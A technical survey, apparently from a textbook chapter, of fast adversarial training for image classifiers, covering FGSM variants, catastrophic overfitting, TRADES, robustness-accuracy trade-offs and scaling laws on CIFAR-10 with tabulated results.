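FGSM training makes two passes per update, but by 2019 it had a poor reputation because networks trained on FGSM examples often had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, noticed that free training works even though it also takes full-size FGSM steps. They suspected that this is because each attack starts from the previous batch's perturbation instead of from zero. If so, any non-zero start might work, and training would not need to repeat batches.

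Their method draws each value of δ at random between −ε and +ε, takes one FGSM step of size 1.25ε, clips the result to ±ε and updates the weights. They combined it with two standard training speed-ups: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and half-precision arithmetic. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Every row uses the same speed-ups.

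| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

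In a shorter run, the method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes on one consumer GPU. Wong and colleagues compared this with 80 hours for the original PGD training and 10 hours for free training. Most of that difference came from other speed-ups and a smaller network. With those same changes, 7-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the faster attack accounts for a factor of about 2.8. PGD training also gained more from running longer, and finished 4.6 points ahead.

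On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training took 12.1 hours on four GPUs and reached 43.4% robust accuracy. Free training reached 43.3% in 52.2 hours, with higher clean accuracy (64.4% against 60.9%).

These results seem to contradict Tramèr and colleagues, whose randomised one-step training failed on MNIST. Wong and colleagues traced the difference to that attack's random start, which moved every pixel by exactly ε/2, and to its half-size gradient step. When they repeated this training with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start evenly from the whole range raised the average to 72.9%. Using a full-size step as well raised it to 86.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.75 points. Wong and colleagues also formally verified small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, proving 96.8% of test predictions robust after FGSM training and 96.7%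 after PGD training. Gradient masking can't explain this result, because the proof doesn't rely on gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two rows of the previous table show 0.00% robust accuracy, although their clean accuracy looks normal. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust at first, then loses all robustness to multi-step attacks within an epoch or two, while still resisting the one-step attack used in training.

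Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked an FGSM-trained network on CIFAR-10 through its collapse at around epoch 23. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. It is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the set, and close to 0 if the two gradients point in unrelated directions.

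| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

FGSM finds the exact worst case when the loss is linear. Before the collapse it came close, with the loss under PGD never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Once the loss bends sharply, one large step can miss the dangerous inputs. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction rises from 0.5 at the original image to 3 halfway to the limit, then falls to 0.2 at the limit. FGSM jumps to the limit and returns an image with a loss of 0.2. Training on that image does nothing about the peak, which PGD finds easily because it takes smaller steps. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this shape in a collapsed network. The PGD perturbations that fooled it lay more often between zero and ±ε, whereas those for a robust network lay mostly close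 to ±ε.

The failure can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. A small random change to the image then switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient completely. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the failure to particular filters.

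The collapse happens too fast to follow in a log with one entry per epoch. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 25 batches and found that robustness fell within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In a similar measurement taken every 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Images the network had classified with the smallest margins lost their robustness first.

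Pan also investigated why training doesn't repair the damage. He compared the network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights, which was still robust, and moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. Along this line the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about 70%. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. The small change in loss is hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw, which should lower the training loss considerably. Pan's softened labels may have hidden part of the change, because they keep the loss fairly high even for correct and confident answers.

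### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Without a random start, FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes and the network may learn to resist only full-size ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running 10-step PGD and then pushing every pixel of the result out to +ε or −ε. Training on these examples gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD and 0.0% for FGSM. Training on full-size changes evidently works if the attack chooses their signs well.

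Their own explanation was that a random start followed by clipping shortens the average perturbation, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. At ε = 8/255, perturbations from the random-start method are about as long as those from plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. They trained with that smaller step and no randomness, and got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with full-size FGSM. In all three cases, they stopped training before any collapse.

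This account predicts that the random start only raises the ε at which training collapses. In their experiments, it raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at higher values of ε. The threshold depends on the setup. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found that random-start training already failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also showed that perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, because their method uses longer perturbations than the random-start method and doesn't collapse.

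More recent work examines what the collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, where a model learns to give a particular answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in the input. An accuracy of 86.7% on FGSM images, which looks like label leaking, fits this view. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features it previously shared between classes. Both ideas are compatible with the loss of linearity, and they may describe the same event in different ways.

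### Catching the collapse

Since the training loss doesn't reveal the collapse, Wong and colleagues checked for it by running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops towards zero, the developer stops training and goes back to the last good checkpoint. The attack's step sizes must add up to at least ε, unlike those in Pan's misleading three-step test.

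Stopping early only partly limits the damage from a collapse. When Wong and colleagues used the oversized step of 16/255, stopping early gave them a network with 40.4% robust accuracy but only 70.9% clean accuracy, about 13 points lower than in a run that did not collapse. The interrupted network has had too little training, and the learning rate has not yet come down.

A check at the end of each epoch also gives no warning. Pan found that the cosine between the directions of the training attack and of PGD dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. That is less than one epoch, so acting in time would require measuring the cosine every 50 batches or so. Even a good validation score doesn't rule out collapse. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept a high validation accuracy under 10-step PGD while its robustness on the test set disappeared.

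### Gradient alignment and stronger noise

Since the one-step attack fails when the loss stops being locally linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps it linear. Their method, GradAlign, adds a multiple of

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

to the training loss, where η is a random point in the perturbation set. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. With it, FGSM training did not collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments, even at ε = 32/255 or after 200 epochs. Long training did still make robustness on the test set slightly worse, which is a sign of robust overfitting, a slower and separate failure.

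GradAlign is slow because its penalty contains gradients, so lowering it requires differentiating through a gradient computation. This made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. In *FastAT Benchmark*, GradAlign took 10.0 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, two hours more than the PGD training it was meant to replace, and produced a less robust model.

De Jorge and colleagues avoid the penalty by using more noise. Their method, N-FGSM, first changes each pixel's value by a random amount of up to 2ε in either direction. It then takes an FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image and trains on the result without clipping it.

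Clipping can remove most of the gradient step. Take a pixel of brightness 120, with ε = 8. In fast adversarial training, the random start might move it to 125 and the step of 10 to 135, but clipping brings it back to 128, so only 3 of the 10 levels remain. The more noise is added, the more of the attack clipping removes. N-FGSM doesn't clip, so its noise might move the same pixel to 132 and its gradient step to 140. The image is now outside the perturbation set, by as much as 16 levels for some pixels, so strictly speaking N-FGSM no longer approximates the inner maximisation. De Jorge and colleagues regard the noise as a change to the training data, and the attack as starting from the noisy image.

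In the paper that introduced it, N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign's robustness with a third of the computation, and the trained networks' loss surfaces looked similarly smooth. Nobody has fully explained why the noise has this effect.

### Penalties on curvature and on changes in the output

Other methods add a penalty but avoid GradAlign's double differentiation. One of them, ELLE, penalises the curvature of the loss near each image. In *FastAT Benchmark*, it took about half as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 but was the least reliable method tested. Its robust accuracy averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

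NuAT instead penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10, close to the 50.5% of PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached only 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD, so success on one dataset is weak evidence that a fix will work on another. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, was more consistent, reaching 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and 26.6% on CIFAR-100 in less than 40% of PGD's training time.

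You and Lee changed the loss and left the attack as it was. A network's raw scores for the classes, before they become probabilities, are called logits. Write z for the logits of the clean image, z′ for those of the attacked image, and p for the probabilities that the network gives the clean image. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits and its curvature is never more than ½, so a quadratic function gives an upper bound on the attacked image's loss:

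L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·(p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

Here y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the clean loss. The second is large if the attack moves the logits in a harmful direction, and the third penalises any change in them.

For example, suppose there are two classes, the clean logits are (2, 0) with the first class correct, and the attack changes them to (0.5, 0.5). The true loss on the attacked image is 0.69. The three terms of the bound are 0.13, 0.24 and 0.63, which add up to 0.99. The third term makes up most of the total, so training on the bound strongly discourages the network from changing its output.

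You and Lee trained several methods with and without this loss on CIFAR-10, and tested them with AutoAttack.

| Base method | Robust accuracy without the bound | With the bound | Hours without | Hours with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 41.38% | 42.82% | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.34% | 38.48% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% | 3.02 | 3.27 |
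| 10-step PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% | 2.34 | 2.64 |

Most methods gained between one and two points. N-FGSM with the bound came within 1.4 points of plain PGD training in less than a third of the time. But random-start FGSM lost almost 5 points, and its clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee attribute this to the poor quality of the examples the attack finds. The formula supports their explanation, because it limits the loss only at the perturbation the attack returned and not at any worse one elsewhere in the set.

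Another version, which starts with the bound and shifts gradually to the usual loss, generally kept more clean accuracy but gave up some of the added robustness.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's own cure, from November 2026, reverses a collapse after it happens. During training, the method keeps a running average of the weights in which each update counts for only 0.05%. A typical collapse takes 75 batches, and the weights from those batches make up less than 4% of the average, so the average is still robust. At the end of each epoch, the method measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method replaces the current weights with the average and continues training.

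A reset can fail if it comes one epoch late. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With the same random seed and a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average already included too much of the collapse, and the run ended at 7.9%.

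The reset also works only if the average it returns to is robust. Under plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts too, so resetting doesn't help. Pan therefore built the method on a stronger form of one-step training that penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. With the reset, robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights, in roughly half the time. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, slightly more than PGD's 26.90%. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

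### The methods compared

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Except in the last two rows, the figures are averages of three runs in *FastAT Benchmark*, followed by the standard deviation. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, so a collapse appears mainly as a low average or a wide spread rather than as 0%. All the one-step methods used averaged weights, so the fair comparison is PGD with averaged weights; without averaging, PGD scored only 44.33%. You and Lee used a different setup, in which N-FGSM alone scored 45.17%, so their row shows what the bound adds but can't be compared directly with the other methods' results.

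| Method | Passes per weight update | Robust accuracy | Minutes | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with K steps, averaged weights | K + 1 | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 | Low, but two-step PGD can collapse at large ε |
| Free | 1 | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 | Collapses at large ε |
| FGSM from zero | 2 | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 | High |
| FGSM from a random start | 2 | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 | High from about 8/255 to 10/255 upwards |
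| N-FGSM | 2 | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 | Low |
| GradAlign | 2, plus differentiation through gradients | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 | Low; none seen up to 32/255 |
| ELLE | 2, plus the curvature penalty | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 49 | High; probably one run in three |
| N-FGSM with the quadratic bound (You and Lee) | About 3 | 47.00% | 42 | Depends on the attack used |
| One-step training with resets (Pan) | About 3 | 50.45% ± 0.20 | 63 | None in four runs |

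## Costs in clean accuracy, model size and data

Besides taking more computation to train, a robust model usually makes more mistakes on unchanged inputs than an ordinary one, has to be larger, and needs far more training data. Larger models and extra data recover some of the lost accuracy.

### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later models lose about as much. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. About half had no published clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of their exact design, so he used a similar design.

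| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Their average clean accuracy | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |

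Only two of the models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network had 3.5% accuracy under PGD attack, and their robust one had 45.8%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust network does better overall only when attackers alter more than about 16% of its inputs, because below that share its extra errors on clean images outnumber the errors it avoids under attack. Similarly, training language models against jailbreaks can make them refuse harmless requests.

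### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. They proved it for a simple made-up distribution in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

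Each weak feature alone gives almost no information about the label, but all of them together give a lot. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

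Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one, and an attacker can always create that conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this example a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%. More data would not help, because the limit applies even when the distribution is known exactly.

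The proof doesn't establish that photographs behave like this distribution. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in standard image datasets. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while the usual ε is 0.031. If an attacker moved both images towards each other by the full ε, they would still be about 0.15 apart. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset would therefore label all these images correctly under any allowed attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods, which produce functions that change too sharply near images or generalise poorly. But the nearest-image classifier needs the labels of the test images in advance,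 so the result shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to learn one from 50,000 training images.

Limited data can cause a trade-off even when the correct rule is perfectly robust and the model can represent it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear regression. In a smaller example of the same effect, each input has two uncorrelated numbers, a with variance 1 and b with variance 9, both averaging zero, and the right answer is always a. A model that gives both numbers a weight of zero has a mean squared error of 1. If it is then trained on one altered but correctly labelled example, a = 1 and b = 1 with the answer 1, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, ½ and ½. The mean squared error on new inputs rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5.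 Adding a second example, a = 1 and b = 0 with the answer 1, would correct the weights to 1 and 0 and reduce the error to zero.

If this explanation is right, the loss in clean accuracy should shrink as data grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did when they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary network to label a large set of unlabelled images, then trains the robust network on those images as well. They proved that this removes the accuracy loss in the linear case.

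A 2025 result supports the replies. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports an adversarially trained network with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the undefended 2017 network. The newer model had the advantages of a more modern design and 50 million generated training images, and it still falls short of the 99.5% that the best ordinary models reach on CIFAR-10. Even so, much of the 7.9-point loss that Mądry and colleagues saw was evidently avoidable.

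### TRADES and its weight β

Developers can also choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Robust error is the share of images the model gets wrong under attack. It is the sum of clean error, the share the model gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share it gets right until an allowed change flips the answer. The 2017 network's robust error of 54.2% consists of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error.

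Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) built TRADES on this split, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are identical. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. β sets the weight of the second term.

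Comparing two models on one image illustrates the effect of β. A confident model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which an attack lowers to 0.6. A less confident model starts at 0.6 and drops to 0.5 under attack.

| | Clean loss | KL under attack | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Cautious model | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

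With β = 1 the confident model has the lower total, and with β = 6 the cautious one does. A high β therefore moves training towards models whose outputs change little but whose answers on clean images are less certain.

On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04%. TRADES therefore has nine points more robust accuracy and about two points less clean accuracy, although some of its robustness advantage depends on stopping training early. The best β varies between network designs. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, with five values of β.

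| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Earlier work found β = 5 best for wide convolutional networks. For the transformer, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, so there was no trade-off between them in that range.

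Newer methods try to improve clean and robust accuracy together. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images near the model's decision boundary, which the model classifies correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual ε can flip. Weakening the attack on these images hardly changed the model's robustness and, at a suitable strength, raised its clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images removed much of the robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on the images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. It then penalises any difference between the model's output for this blend and its outputs for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

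| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT improves on PGD training by about one point in both clean and robust accuracy for the smaller network. For the larger one, the gain in clean accuracy is within the noise. In another comparison, PGD training with averaged weights reached 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy, while a version of RAAT built on a stronger method reached 82.76% and 51.65%, so part of the gain in robust accuracy again came from giving up clean accuracy. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, more than nine points above the RAAT version.

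### Why robust models need to be larger

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks learned to classify digits well under ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples at ε = 0.3, they predicted the same digit for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

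The reason is the shape of the decision boundary, the border between the regions a model assigns to different classes. Ordinary training only needs a boundary that separates the training points, while adversarial training needs one that separates the boxes around those points, which contain every point the attacker can reach.

Two points of class A lie at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), and one point of class B lies at (2, 0). The horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the classes. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.4 can push every point across that line, so robust accuracy is zero. The positions the attacker can reach form a box around each point. No straight line separates the A boxes from the B box, because the B box lies between the A boxes and reaches up to 0.4, while the A boxes reach down to 0.1. A curve that rises over the B box does separate them, but the model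 must be able to represent that curve. A model limited to straight lines can classify at most two of the three points robustly, which is no better than always predicting A. The tiny MNIST networks probably ended up predicting a single digit for a similar reason.

Some real images also need a larger model than others. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust models of each of four designs, using six methods with ten random seeds each. For each design, they counted the training images that all 60 models got wrong, taking each model at its most robust point in training. The count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network meant for phones, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Most of the images that every MobileNet-V2 model got wrong were therefore learnable in principle. Going from WideResNet-28-10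 to WideResNet-34-10 reduced the count only slightly, and some of the remaining images may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

A larger network can also raise robust accuracy considerably. One 2021 method on the leaderboard trained three networks on the same 100 million generated images. A ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, reached 58.50% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10, with about 36 million, reached 63.38%, and a WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million, reached 66.10%. Clean accuracy rose less, from 87.35% to 87.50% and 88.74%.

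### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a setting where the need for extra data can be calculated. The two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on θ* and −θ*, with normally distributed noise. The most accurate linear classifier uses θ* as its weights and is also the most robust, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict here. The only difficulty is estimating θ* from noisy examples.

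Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights w.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 29% |
| 9 | above 99.9% | 99% |
| 25 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

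With one training example, every weight is mostly noise. On a clean input, the errors in the weights w largely cancel out over 10,000 coordinates. An attack shrinks the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where the errors add up instead, so it removes about 20,000 from a margin of 10,000. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in w, so the attack shrinks the margin less.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap between the data needed for clean accuracy and the data needed for robustness grows with the input dimension d. In their first model, if the noise is suitably small compared with the fourth root of d, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but for a fixed perturbation size ε, the number of examples any learning method needs to become robust grows roughly as √d. In a second model, where each feature takes only two values, rounding the inputs removes the need for extra data, much as thresholding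 helped on MNIST.

The extra examples don't all need labels. Wang and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian model, on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap when a classifier trained on the labelled examples labels them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues had already used this idea on photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where an ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 additional images. Later researchers generated the additional images instead. The table gives RobustBench results for one design, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10.

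| Images added to the 50,000 originals | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real, without human labels | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training methods also changed over these years, so the images don't account for all of the improvement. Wu and colleagues isolated the images' effect by training one transformer on different mixes of real and generated images, with everything else held fixed. Trained on the 50,000 real images alone, it reached 77.16% clean and 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. With generated images alone, it reached 94.41% and 73.56%. The best robust accuracy, 73.77%, came from a mix with 90% generated images. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10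 itself, so a robust model can evidently benefit from many new variations on a small dataset, without any outside photographs.

### Scaling laws and the current record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much larger models and more generated data could improve robustness. They made 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total. To fit their scaling laws, they varied the number of weights from 6 million to 316 million, the number of training images from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of the images. They measured quality by FID, a score for how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, where zero is ideal.

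One of their fitted laws predicts the loss on test images, a TRADES loss that mixes clean and attacked performance:

loss = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

A is 6.69. B and E depend on image quality, with B equal to 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E equal to 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows, but neither kind of growth changes E. Poorer images raise E, which lowers the maximum robustness that a model of any size can reach.

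With Bartoldson and colleagues' best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, the largest model and 100 million images give a loss of about 0.06 + 0.11 + 0.56 = 0.73. Their fitted conversion from loss to accuracy turns this into about 71% robust accuracy. Because the exponents are small, doubling the model would add only roughly 0.7 points, and doubling the data roughly 1.2.

The law also showed that the previous best model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for its number of training images. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training compute. With the same compute, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point more. Their largest network, with 366 million weights, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 300 million different generated images, some of them more than once.

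That network still led the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard in April 2026, and none of the entries Bunzel analysed in July 2026 were newer than 2024. The highest score he lists, 75.28%, is for a modified version of the same network. RobustBench ranks that version second because an attack adapted to the modification lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for their transformer, which is higher than the leader's score, but the transformer isn't on the leaderboard. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower. The leader there, from 2023, has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, and Wu and colleagues report 82.45% and 44.07%.

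In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that scaling alone would not close the remaining gap to human robustness in any practical time. They estimated that closing it would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited images of perfect quality, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs then available. The forecast assumes that model designs and training methods don't change. The transformer results suggest that other designs can do better, but they are only 1.3 points above the 2024 record, which is too small a gain to overturn the forecast.

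### When the attack changes the right answer

Even with perfect images and unlimited size, the law predicts a loss of 0.48, or about 90% robust accuracy. To find out why, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had misclassified. Assuming they would have correctly classified every image the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. They did about 25 points better on the clean versions of the same 2,629 images. Based on their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

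The result comes from only three people in one laboratory, but it weakens the argument from the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can't turn a horse image in the dataset into any of the dataset's dog images, but the attacker may still be able to turn it into something that looks like a dog. A model that follows human judgement fails the robustness test on such an image, so a small part of the trade-off does seem to be inherent at ε = 8/255. The same problem can occur in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse image that the standard 10-step training attack had changed into something between a horse and a dog, while the training label was still "horse".

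## Why the training objective keeps moving and convergence is slow

In ordinary training, a photograph in the dataset stays the same from one epoch to the next. In adversarial training, the attack makes a new version of it from the model's current gradients, so each weight update changes the training data as well as the model. Training still minimizes a fixed objective, the worst-case loss as a function of the weights, but the inputs that produce that loss change as the weights change.

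### A game with one weight

The smallest example has one weight w, one perturbation δ between −1 and +1, and the loss wδ. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can be negative. The worst δ is +1 if w is positive and −1 if w is negative, so the worst-case loss is |w| and the best weight is 0. For a given δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is δ, so a step with learning rate 0.3 changes w by −0.3δ. The table starts from w = 0.5 and compares finding the worst δ again before each update with finding it once and keeping it.

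| Updates | Fresh δ: w | Worst δ | Worst-case loss | Frozen δ = +1: w | Recorded loss | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | +1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

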